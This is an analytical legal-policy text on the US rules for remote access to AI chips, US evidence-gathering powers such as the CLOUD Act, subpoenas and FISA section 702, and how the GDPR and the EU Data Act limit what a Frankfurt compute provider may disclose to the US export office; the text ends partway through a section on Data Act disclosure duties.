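It can also be hard to determine where a company is headquartered. Two reporters covering the same rule on the same day disagreed about Megaspeed, a company US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Stan describes it as a Singapore company, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it Chinese. The location of its headquarters would decide whether a data centre needed a licence to serve it.

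Resellers make this harder still. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so an operator that rents 1,000 chips to a Singaporean reseller has to ask who uses them. The reseller may regard its customer list as its most valuable secret and may compete with the operator for the same customers. Some operators will accept a written assurance instead, which is easy to obtain but of little use if the reseller is dishonest.

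These rules create no general duty to send customer files to the US government. Most records go from the customer to the operator, and perhaps on to the chip seller. They reach BIS when someone applies for a licence, claims the exemption for American companies or comes under investigation. The export regulations also require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years and produce them when officials ask. An operator could therefore do all its checks in Frankfurt and send nothing abroad for years, until an official asks for a particular file.

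### How industry and security analysts see the rule

Security-minded politicians welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it an important step in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule is less strict than his statement, because it lets BIS approve a rental to a Chinese company of any size.

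Industry has worried more about liability. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. Morrison Foerster told clients that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major effects on many industries. The firm advised data centre operators to review their contracts and customer checks promptly.

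The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment period, as Johnson explains. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff will have to interpret a text they did not write when they process licences and answer questions about linked data centres.

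BIS says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, and the case for it is strong given that aim. Forbidding a Chinese company to buy 1,000 chips achieved little if the company could rent them in a neighbouring country. The rule's success will depend on ownership checks by thousands of salespeople and compliance officers, many of whom stand to lose customers if they check too closely.

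### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Congress has been working on the same gap. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law to let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House has passed one version, H.R. 2683, and the Senate has a narrower one, S. 3519. IAPS compared the two bills before the November rule appeared.

The House and Senate texts differ mainly in which cloud services they cover. Customers can rent bare computing power (*infrastructure as a service*), a managed environment for building software or training models (*platform as a service*), or a finished application such as a chatbot (*software as a service*). The Senate text covers only infrastructure. The House definition of remote access appears broad enough to include finished applications. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the Senate text, because a company barred from renting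 bare chips could otherwise train its model on a managed service that runs on the same chips.

Covering applications would have larger consequences because it would give BIS clear authority over who may use an American AI model. The Commerce Secretary has already tried to exercise similar control, in a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. The letter relied on existing controls on military-intelligence uses, but IAPS considers it unclear whether those controls extend to people who use a model over the internet without receiving its weights. It suggests Congress could use the bill to define BIS's authority over this kind of use.

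The bill still matters in at least three situations, even though BIS has acted without it. The November rule applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, and on the usual definitions a sale within the United States is none of these. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore seems to be outside the rule. The rule is also weak against long-standing rentals abroad, where there may be no new transfer for BIS to penalise. This may be why the 90-day provision puts future supplies at risk. Finally, a company could argue in court that Congress gave BIS power over goods but not services, though an explicit statute would largely end that argument.

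The Senate text could also leave BIS worse off in some ways. It applies to users from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, while the November rule covers all of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo. And if Congress expressly authorised controls on infrastructure alone, a provider of managed platforms could argue that Congress had chosen to leave platforms out. But the Senate text is wider than the rule in that it includes any entity located in one of the countries it names. It would therefore cover a German carmaker's office in Shanghai, which the November rule does not cover because the carmaker's headquarters are in Germany.

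The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location and would require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted. This would help find smuggled chips, but it would not identify customers who rent chips that are where they should be.

Supporters of bills like these often try to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027 on 8 December 2026, after the House had passed its own version in July. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on forests, one on water projects and one called "Other Matters", so a provision on chips would not be unusual. Both chambers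 must pass the negotiated text and the president must sign it before it becomes law. The enacted version is a more reliable guide to whether either chip bill is in force than summaries of the earlier House and Senate drafts, which may describe provisions that negotiators later changed or dropped.

### Orders that follow the company

The other route began in December 2013, when a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant in a drugs case for an email account that Microsoft hosted. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not apply to data abroad. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, so nothing would happen in Ireland that required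 Irish permission.

Microsoft lost in the district court but won on appeal in 2016. The appeals court reasoned that the 1986 law protected the privacy of stored communications, and that the intrusion on this privacy would take place in Ireland, where the data were. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month and the justices dismissed the dispute as moot. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must produce the data that the 1986 law requires if they are in its "possession, custody, or control", even if they are stored in Dublin.

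This duty probably covers many companies that rent out AI chips. The 1986 law applies to any "remote computing service", which it defines as computer storage or processing that a company offers to the public over a network. A cloud company that rents H100s to anyone easily meets this definition. A company that leases an entire cluster to one customer under a negotiated contract might argue that it offers nothing to the public.

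Whether an American company controls data held by its foreign subsidiary depends on more than ownership. For example, the parent may be able to open a German subsidiary's customer file from Virginia, or the subsidiary may keep the file on a separate system that the parent's staff cannot enter. American courts differ on whether control requires a legal right to obtain a document or only the practical ability to get it. In a 2019 white paper, the Justice Department argued that the CLOUD Act also covers foreign companies that do enough business in the United States to fall under the authority of American courts.

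The amount of evidence that officials need depends on what they want:

| Power | What it can produce | Who approves it | What officials must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Customer's name, address, session times, network address, type of service, means of payment | The agency itself or a grand jury, under a statute | Relevance to an authorised inquiry |
| Court order for records | Other records about the customer, such as detailed logs | A judge | Specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation |
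| Search warrant | Content, such as messages, code and stored data | A judge | Probable cause that it holds evidence of a crime |
| FISA section 702 | Communications of targeted foreigners abroad | Two senior officials, with yearly court review of the procedures | A foreign-intelligence purpose |

The first row is the most useful for compute oversight because it covers much of what an overseer would ask first. BIS can issue its own subpoenas when it investigates breaches of export rules. In the Frankfurt case, officials who suspected that a blacklisted company was behind the start-up could probably use a subpoena to learn who signed up, how the customer paid and when it connected. They would need a judge's approval for detailed logs and a warrant for the code. A list of shareholders fits these categories less clearly, and the provider might contest a subpoena for it.

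### When a provider can object

The CLOUD Act allows a provider to ask a court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law. The court's assessment is called *comity* review, after the principle that courts should respect other countries' laws where they reasonably can. The judge weighs the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider would face abroad, the customer's links to the United States, the importance of the data to the investigation and the chance of getting the data another way.

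The procedure covers only the contents of communications. It is unavailable if the customer is American or lives in the United States, and the foreign law must be that of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act. The United Kingdom and Australia concluded the first two of these agreements. A provider in Frankfurt could not use the procedure to withhold a start-up's login records, even if it met the other conditions, because login records are not contents.

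A provider can still ask the court to apply the older, judge-made version of comity, which the Act leaves in place. Judges consider similar factors under that version but have more discretion, so the provider has less certainty. They may also give weight to how likely the provider is to be punished under the foreign law. A provider with a letter from a German regulator threatening a fine is in a stronger position than one that can point only to a law nobody enforces.

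### Intelligence collection under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the US government to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and to compel service providers to help. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence approve categories of intelligence for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews their procedures but does not approve each target. A law passed in April 2024 extended the duty to help to more companies, including service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This can include a data centre operator that never handles its customers' messages. The 2024 law also set section 702 to expire in April 2026, so its current status depends on what Congress has enacted since.

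An intelligence agency could plausibly use this power against a foreign company that was secretly training a model for a hostile military, but the power would be a poor tool for a regulator. The information comes from intercepted communications, which may never mention how many chips the company rents. Much of it is also secret, and a regulator usually has to give reasons when it refuses a licence or fines a provider.

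### Whether these powers could support routine reporting

Suppose the US government wanted every American provider to send it a monthly list of customers abroad with more than 759 H100s, including each customer's owners and chip-hours. Most of the companies listed would be under no suspicion, and providers would have to collect information they don't already record.

The Stored Communications Act does not work for this because officials must tie each demand to an inquiry and can obtain only what the provider already has. A subpoena can obtain an ownership chart from a provider's files, but it cannot make the provider check who owns its customers. BIS could try to extend one investigation to all large customers, but courts can refuse unreasonably broad subpoenas, and providers would have a strong reason to challenge one that exposed them to fines in Europe. Section 702 does not work either,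 because it authorises intelligence collection against chosen targets and does not create a register of ordinary customers.

Export licences are a much better way to require regular reports, because BIS can make reporting a condition of a licence without showing that any particular customer has done something wrong. It already requires regular reports from sellers who use the exemption for American companies in the five countries. But these conditions apply only to businesses that need a licence or claim an exemption. An American provider in Frankfurt with no large customers from the listed countries may need neither. A general reporting duty for such providers would require a new statute or a new rule like the one proposed in 2024.

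A provider that accepted monthly reporting as a condition of getting its chips would also have agreed to disclose other people's information. The start-up's directors and investors in Berlin are not parties to the licence, and the provider's promise to BIS does not by itself permit it under European law to send BIS their names.

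## Testing a disclosure under EU data protection law

The GDPR determines whether the provider may send BIS those names, because the provider handles the data through its business in Germany. A lawyer would first ask whether the record contains personal data, since the GDPR restricts only that. If it does, the lawyer needs to know who has the power to decide on the disclosure, what legal ground supports it, whether the GDPR's rule on demands from foreign authorities applies, and what permits the data to leave the EU.

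The disclosure and the transfer abroad need separate legal grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, calls this the "two-step test". A foreign authority's request alone satisfies neither step, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025).

### Which records are personal data

The Berlin start-up's registered name and headquarters country, like its chip-hours, usually fall outside the GDPR because they describe a company rather than a person. Very small businesses can be an exception, for example if a company's name is also its founder's name. That exception is unlikely to apply here, because few businesses that small rent 759 H100s.

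The name and work email address of the start-up's contact person are personal data, even though she is acting for a company. A shared email address for the accounts department usually is not.

The names of individual owners are personal data too. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public. On 3 September 2026 it ruled in *Jautiva* on unrestricted public access to the shareholder details of public limited companies. In *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, Allioui (2026) treats the newer case as a continuation of the older one. The two cases make it hard to argue that shareholders' names are merely business information. They do not stop a provider from asking who owns a customer, because both concerned publication to everyone, which is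 more intrusive than telling one agency.

Login records are usually personal data too. The Court held in *Breyer* (2016) that even a changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator with a legal means of finding out who used it.

Workload content is the hardest to classify, because the provider normally hasn't read it. A chatbot's prompts will include people's names and medical complaints, while the data for a weather model probably won't. The EDPB concluded in a 2024 opinion that even a model's weights can count as personal data if someone could extract information about people from them. A provider that receives a demand for a disk whose contents it hasn't read should assume the disk holds personal data.

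### Replacing names with codes

A provider might try to avoid the problem by sending BIS a code instead of each person's name and keeping the list of names in Frankfurt. Lawyers call such data *pseudonymised*, and the leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025.

The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 107/25*, 2025). It invited their comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, after replacing each name with a code and keeping the key. The SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates EU institutions,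 found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The General Court, the EU's lower court, partly annulled that finding, and the Court of Justice then overturned the annulment.

The Court accepted that the same coded data can be personal for one party and not for another. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The SRB comes under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that that regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does.

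Codes offer much less protection against BIS than against a consultancy such as Deloitte, which had no access to the SRB's key. BIS may be able to subpoena the key from an American parent company, or identify a director from the German company register, so the data would probably still be personal data for BIS. The Court did not decide whether the transfer rules apply when data are personal for the sender but anonymous for the recipient, because the dispute was about the duty to inform. A cautious provider would assume they do.

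The ruling also affects what providers tell their customers. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) notes that the duty to inform applies when data is collected. A provider that expects to send contact names to BIS should therefore say so in the privacy notice people see when they open an account, because if it waits until a demand arrives, it will already have breached the duty.

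In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and it has since paused its talks because of a split in its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Providers should plan on the current definition.

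### Who may decide to disclose

The GDPR distinguishes the *controller*, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the *processor*, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. A compute provider is usually both. It is the controller of the customer file, because it collects contact names and payment details for its own purposes, and a processor of the start-up's training data and the prompts of the start-up's users. The provider is also the controller of access logs it keeps for its own security, but the start-up is normally the controller of a log of who used its chatbot.

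Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. An American order meets neither condition, so the EDPB expects a processor that receives a foreign demand to inform the controller without undue delay and follow its instructions. The processor may decline to inform the controller only if EU or member state law forbids it to tell the controller on important public interest grounds. An American secrecy order does not meet that test. A processor that discloses the data on its own initiative becomes a controller for that disclosure and needs its own legal grounds for it.

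If officials suspect the start-up of hiding a training run and ask the provider for the start-up's code and data, the provider has to warn the start-up. The officials can avoid this by asking for records that the provider controls, such as chip-hours, or by working with German authorities, who may have the power to order the provider to stay silent.

If the start-up rents through a reseller, the reseller is the processor and the operator is a sub-processor, and the operator has to pass any demand it receives back through the reseller to the start-up. EDPB guidance in 2024 increased the auditing and documentation that controllers must do when choosing and using processors, according to Mondaq's *Developments in Data Protection Law* (2024). Before renting any chips, a careful European customer may therefore ask how a provider would respond to a BIS demand.

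### A legal ground for the disclosure

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data. The table applies the EDPB's guidance on foreign requests to a provider sending a person's name to BIS.

| Article 6 ground | Could it support the disclosure? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Rarely, because people seldom have a free choice when an authority is using its official powers |
| Contract with the person | No |
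| Legal obligation | Only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law, including an international agreement |
| Vital interests | Only in emergencies, such as the abduction of a child |
| Public task | Only if EU or member state law provides for the cooperation |
| Legitimate interests | In exceptional circumstances, after a balancing test |

Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the "legal obligation" basis applies only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. US export rules therefore do not provide this basis for disclosing a name, although businesses often expect them to because they face penalties in the United States if they refuse.

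That usually leaves legitimate interests as the legal ground. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, set three conditions for relying on it. The interest must be legitimate, which means lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time. The disclosure must be necessary, which it is not if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the provider's interest. The provider must assess all three conditions before it discloses any data.

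A provider can plausibly show an interest in keeping its chip supply and avoiding American penalties. It is harder to show that the disclosure is necessary, because BIS mainly needs to know where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and a founder's passport number does not help establish that. Whether the provider's interest outweighs the individual's depends on which record is disclosed. A director whose name is already in the German company register loses little if BIS learns it too, but an engineer would not expect a foreign government to receive a record of her working hours.

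The EDPB is sceptical of relying on this ground for foreign demands. In 2019, when considering the CLOUD Act, it took the view that people's rights would outweigh a provider's interest in avoiding sanctions in the situation it examined. That situation involved criminal investigations, which can lead to prison, so the balance may be more favourable to disclosure when an export licensing office wants to know who signed a contract.

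EU law also limits what a provider may collect in the first place. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot rely on legitimate interests to collect and store data in case law enforcement asks for them, if this is unrelated to its own commercial activity. The same reasoning probably applies to data collected in case an export regulator asks. A provider may check who owns a customer to decide whether it can lawfully supply that customer, but it would have much more trouble defending a record of engineers' nationalities kept only in case US authorities requested it.

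### Export licences and Article 48

Article 48 covers foreign court judgments and administrative decisions that require a company to hand over personal data. Authorities in the EU may recognise or enforce them only if they are based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. If BIS ordered the Frankfurt operator to produce a file and no agreement applied, a German court would not enforce the order. Article 48 does not forbid the operator from complying voluntarily, but the disclosure would still have to pass both steps of the test.

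It is less obvious whether a condition in an export licence counts as a foreign "decision". Suppose BIS grants the Frankfurt operator a licence on condition that it reports who its customers are every month. The operator could argue that nobody required it to disclose anything, because it applied for the licence and could have turned the chips down.

This argument is weak because the EDPB reads Article 48 broadly. In its view, the article covers official requests whatever they are called, even if the company could refuse without penalty. Its examples include requests from the authorities that approve medicines and medical devices. Drug companies choose to apply for approval, just as exporters choose to apply for a licence, so a reporting condition in an export licence is probably a "decision" too.

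By contrast, section 744.24 of the export regulations, which contains the November 2026 rule, applies to everyone and does not order any particular operator to send data to BIS. So an operator that checks its customers because of this section has not received a foreign decision.

Article 48 also does not apply if an American chip seller holds the licence and asks the operator for information as a term of the sale, because BIS has not made a request to anyone in the EU. The EDPB takes the same view when an authority asks a parent company in its own country for data, even if the parent has to get the data from its EU subsidiary.

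The EDPB tells companies to refer a foreign authority to the national authority if a treaty provides for cooperation between governments on the matter. It knows of few agreements that let a foreign authority obtain data directly from a company. Its example is a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, but that protocol was not yet in force when the EDPB adopted the guidelines in June 2025.

### What counts as a transfer

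Chapter V of the GDPR governs transfers of personal data out of the EU. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023) set three criteria for a transfer: the sender is subject to the GDPR, it sends the data or makes them available to another controller or processor, and that recipient is outside the EU.

Letting someone outside the EU open a file can be a transfer even if nobody copies it. If a German subsidiary lets its American parent's staff in Virginia open the Frankfurt customer file, that is a transfer, because the parent and the subsidiary are separate companies. If the Frankfurt business is only a branch, it is legally part of the American company, so access from Virginia would probably not be a transfer. The rest of the GDPR would still apply, and sending the file to BIS would be a transfer.

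A company needs one of three kinds of permission to send personal data outside the EU. The simplest is an *adequacy decision*, a European Commission finding that a country or scheme protects personal data well enough. Without one, the company can use safeguards such as *standard contractual clauses*, Commission-written terms that bind the recipient to protect the data. Article 49 of the GDPR allows a few exceptions when neither is available.

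### The Data Privacy Framework and the pending appeal

The Commission has approved three schemes for sending personal data to the United States. The Court of Justice struck down the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 (*Schrems I*) and Privacy Shield in 2020 (*Schrems II*). WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the Court found US surveillance fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress. *Schrems II* left standard contractual clauses in place, but companies that use them must now check whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to comply with them.

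President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limited intelligence collection and led to the creation of the Data Protection Review Court, an executive-branch body that hears complaints from Europeans. The Commission then approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

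The framework does not cover a transfer directly to BIS. Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) describes it as a system in which US companies certify themselves. The adequacy decision applies only to organisations on the framework's list. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the list, but it cannot join because membership is open only to organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Transportation.

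The framework may not last. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul it, lost on 3 September 2025 and appealed the following month. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) gives four grounds for his appeal:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not protect their independence.
- The review court is not a tribunal previously established by law.
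- US agencies can collect personal data in bulk without prior approval from a court or other independent authority.
- The president can secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection.

The General Court had rejected all of these arguments. It held that subsequent judicial review of bulk collection was enough under *Schrems II*. When Duball reported on the case on 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the appeal.

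The framework faces another challenge from *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 2026 ruling in which the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and the Commission had relied partly on the FTC's independence. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for these transfers. In July, the EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework. Duball reported that officials from both sides expressed confidence in the framework at a November conference, where the Commission's representative said the ruling mainly affected the framework's commercial side rather than government access to data.

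Compute providers can still rely on the framework while the appeal is pending. Many will want standard contractual clauses as a backup, but how well these work would depend on why the Court struck down the framework. If it objected only to the loss of the FTC's independence, the clauses should survive, because they rely on other institutions for enforcement. If it objected to US surveillance, the same problem would affect transfers under the clauses. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) called the framework politically fragile after the General Court's decision, and events since then support this.

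### What Article 49 allows

An operator that sends data directly to BIS cannot use the framework, and a government agency is unlikely to sign standard contractual clauses, so the operator usually has to rely on an exception in Article 49. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly and says they mainly concern occasional, non-repetitive transfers.

The most useful exception covers transfers necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, including in proceedings before regulators. If BIS accused the Frankfurt operator of supplying a blacklisted company, the operator could send the names it needed for its defence. The EDPB's 2018 guidelines on Article 49 also apply the exception to a company seeking approval for a merger abroad, so it may extend to a single application for an export licence. A company cannot rely on the exception merely because an investigation might happen in the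 future.

Another exception covers disclosures made for important reasons of public interest, but EU or member state law must recognise the interest. The EU has its own export controls on goods with military uses, so a provider has an argument for using this exception when the suspected use is a weapons programme. The argument is much weaker if the US is worried that a Chinese company might train a better chatbot.

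A last-resort exception allows a transfer for a company's own "compelling" legitimate interests. The transfer must be non-repetitive and concern a limited number of people, and the company must inform them and its data protection regulator. A provider could conceivably use this exception once for a serious case, but not to send BIS a list every month.

### Four routes to Washington

The same information can reach BIS directly from the operator or through an American parent, the company that sold the chips or a German authority, and the legal position differs for each route.

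| Route | Does Article 48 apply? | Ground for the transfer | Most suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator to BIS | Yes, if BIS demands the data | Usually Article 49 | A single case or licence application | Cannot support regular reports |
| Subsidiary to US parent to BIS | No, if BIS asks the parent | Data Privacy Framework, if the parent has joined, or standard clauses | Targeted requests to American providers | Depends on the framework surviving |
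| Operator to chip seller to BIS | No, if the seller asks as a term of sale | Framework or standard clauses, depending on the seller | Confirming that a sale needs no licence | Reveals customers to a supplier |
| Operator to German authority to BIS | No | Agreement or arrangement between the authorities | Regular or sensitive reporting | Needs German consent and probably new law |

An American parent can receive the data far more easily than BIS can. If the parent has joined the framework, its German subsidiary can regularly send it names without using Article 49. The framework's principles then allow the parent to disclose the names when US law requires it to. A name can therefore reach the same official more easily through the parent in Virginia than directly from the subsidiary in Frankfurt.

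The subsidiary still needs a legal ground under Article 6. If the parent wants the file only to pass it on to BIS, the subsidiary must consider that when it weighs its interests against those of the people named. A regulator could also object under Article 44, which is meant to stop onward transfers from undermining the GDPR's protection.

Chip sellers need less information. A seller has to know whether the data centre will serve customers that trigger the licence requirement, and the operator can often answer without naming anyone. If a name is necessary and the seller is American, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework may cover the transfer. If the seller is a server manufacturer in Taiwan, which has no adequacy decision, the operator would normally need standard contractual clauses.

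Going through a German authority is the most legally secure route, though probably the slowest. If German law required operators to report certain customers to Germany's export control office, the operators would have a legal obligation under Article 6, and the data would not leave the EU at that stage. The office could check the records and send BIS only the data BIS needed.

The office could pass on names regularly only under a binding agreement between the two governments or an administrative arrangement between their regulators. The EDPB expects binding agreements to include enforceable rights for individuals, limits on further sharing, and independent supervision and redress. BIS would therefore have to limit what it told other American agencies.

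### What a provider risks

The GDPR's highest fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, apply to disclosures without an Article 6 ground and transfers without a Chapter V ground. For a cloud company with revenue of €100 billion, the maximum would be €4 billion. A processor that breaches Article 28 faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

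Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for unlawful transfers of user data to the United States, and TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly for unlawful transfers to China. Both cases involved very large numbers of users over long periods. A provider that sent BIS the names of three directors after a documented assessment would be in a much better position, and a fine near the maximum would be surprising.

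Regulators can also order a company to stop transferring data, which may matter more than a fine to a provider that has promised BIS regular reports. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how regulators should use fines in relation to their other powers.

### How much checking and reporting the GDPR allows

Supporters of compute oversight can reasonably argue that limited customer checks easily pass the GDPR's tests. Banks already identify their customers and the people who own or control them, and a provider that rents out thousands of chips has good commercial reasons to do the same. Most of the information it needs is about companies rather than individuals. The provider can do the checks in Frankfurt, so Chapter V does not apply unless it sends the results outside the EEA.

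The comparison with banks is imperfect because EU money-laundering law requires banks to make these checks, so they can rely on a legal obligation under Article 6. Compute providers have no equivalent law and must justify their checks as a legitimate interest, which gives them less freedom to collect passport copies or keep files for years. The basic checks should still pass, but the provider has to justify each additional item.

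Critics of routine reporting have a strong case against sending individuals' names to a foreign government every month. Most of these people would be under no suspicion, so the disclosure would be hard to defend as necessary. Article 49 would not support a direct transfer either, because the transfer would be repetitive. A similar dispute is under way over tax. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports that the leader of a group representing "accidental" US citizens wants the EDPB to confirm that its limits on large-scale, systematic transfers still apply to automatic exchanges of tax information.

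The GDPR allows some routine reporting. A monthly list of each customer's company name, chip-hours and ultimate parent's headquarters would contain little or no personal data. The column for individual owners is harder to justify. Sending the list through an American parent might solve the transfer problem for that column, but the subsidiary would still have to justify disclosing data about people who had done nothing to attract attention. Regular reports on individuals therefore need a basis in EU or German law and, in practice, an agreement with the United States.

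In the Frankfurt case, the US government sent its order to the provider's American headquarters, so Article 48 does not apply. The GDPR does not prevent the provider from disclosing the start-up's corporate owners and chip-hours. It could probably also disclose the name of the director who signed the contract, if its headquarters has joined the framework and it has recorded its assessment. It should withhold the passport copies, and also the login records unless the ownership papers look false. If American officials insist on the whole file, the provider will have to either persuade them to go through the German authorities or ask a US court to narrow the order.

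## Other laws that limit disclosure to a foreign government

The GDPR lets the provider report the start-up's chip-hours to the US government because they are not personal data. Another EU law, the Data Act, restricts what cloud companies may tell foreign governments about their business customers. France, Switzerland and China have stricter laws, under which an employee who answers an American official's question can commit an offence even if the answer names nobody.

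### Article 32 of the Data Act

Article 32 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, limits foreign governments' access to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. The Act defines cloud services by a shared pool of resources that customers can take up and release quickly. The article therefore covers a company that rents out chips on demand from such a pool, but it may not cover one that leases a whole cluster to one customer for years.

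A provider must take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. Such measures include encryption, limits on which staff can open files, and a policy of contesting foreign orders.

As under the GDPR, European courts will enforce a foreign order only if it rests on an international agreement. Without an agreement, a provider that would risk breaking EU or national law by obeying may hand over the data only if:

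- the foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects;
- a foreign court can review the provider's objection;
- that court can take account of the interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider may ask a national authority whether an order meets these conditions, and must ask if it thinks the order affects national security or defence. If the authority doesn't reply within a month, the provider may refuse the order. Germany's contact point is its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. According to the regulator's *International governmental access to data*, an opinion on the three conditions is advisory, but an opinion on national security is binding.

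A provider that is allowed to disclose data must give only the minimum that a reasonable reading of the request permits. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless the request serves law enforcement and the investigation requires secrecy.

### A request for one customer's chip-hours

If BIS subpoenas the Frankfurt provider for the Berlin start-up's chip-hours, the provider first has to work out whether disclosure might break any European law, since the three conditions apply only if it might. Trade-secret law is the most likely problem. The start-up rented 4,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours, and a competitor could use that number to estimate the size of the model the start-up is building. If the start-up has taken reasonable steps to keep the number secret, German law probably protects it as a trade secret.

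The start-up can waive this protection in its contract. A provider that expects questions from BIS should therefore have its customers agree in advance to let it disclose chip-hours to export-control authorities, which is much easier than arguing about Article 32 later. But the Bundesnetzagentur reads the article more strictly than its wording seems to require. In its guidance, it tells providers to check, when no treaty applies, both that there is no conflict and that the foreign legal system has adequate safeguards.

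A subpoena about one customer has a good chance of meeting the three conditions, because it is specific, BIS must go to federal court to enforce it, and American judges can take foreign law into account.

Monthly reports on every large customer, required as a condition of an export licence, would be much harder to justify under Article 32 of the Data Act, because most of these customers are not suspects and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's licensing decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Nobody has settled whether a licence condition is a "decision" under Article 32, but the EDPB's broad reading of similar words in the GDPR suggests it could be. A report with no personal data could therefore satisfy the GDPR and still breach the Data Act.

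If the provider answers the subpoena, the single total of 5.76 million chip-hours should be enough for BIS to estimate the job's size. Hourly logs would also show when the job failed or paused, which BIS does not need for that estimate.

The provider must tell the customer about requests for "its data". The provider could argue that billing records belong to it, not the customer, but telling the start-up is safer. The exception for law enforcement is not limited to European authorities, so the provider could stay silent during an American criminal investigation, but not when a licensing officer asks a routine question.

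American officials can also obtain data through the parent company, as they can under the GDPR. The Bundesnetzagentur says Article 32 does not restrict exchanges between businesses, so a German subsidiary may send chip-hour records to its parent in Virginia, where BIS can demand them. A regulator might still object if the subsidiary had no business reason for sending them, because the provider has a duty to prevent unlawful access.

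### What Article 28 makes public

Article 28 of the Data Act requires cloud providers to state on their websites which jurisdiction governs the infrastructure behind each service. They must also describe in general terms how they prevent unlawful access by foreign governments, and list these web pages in their contracts.

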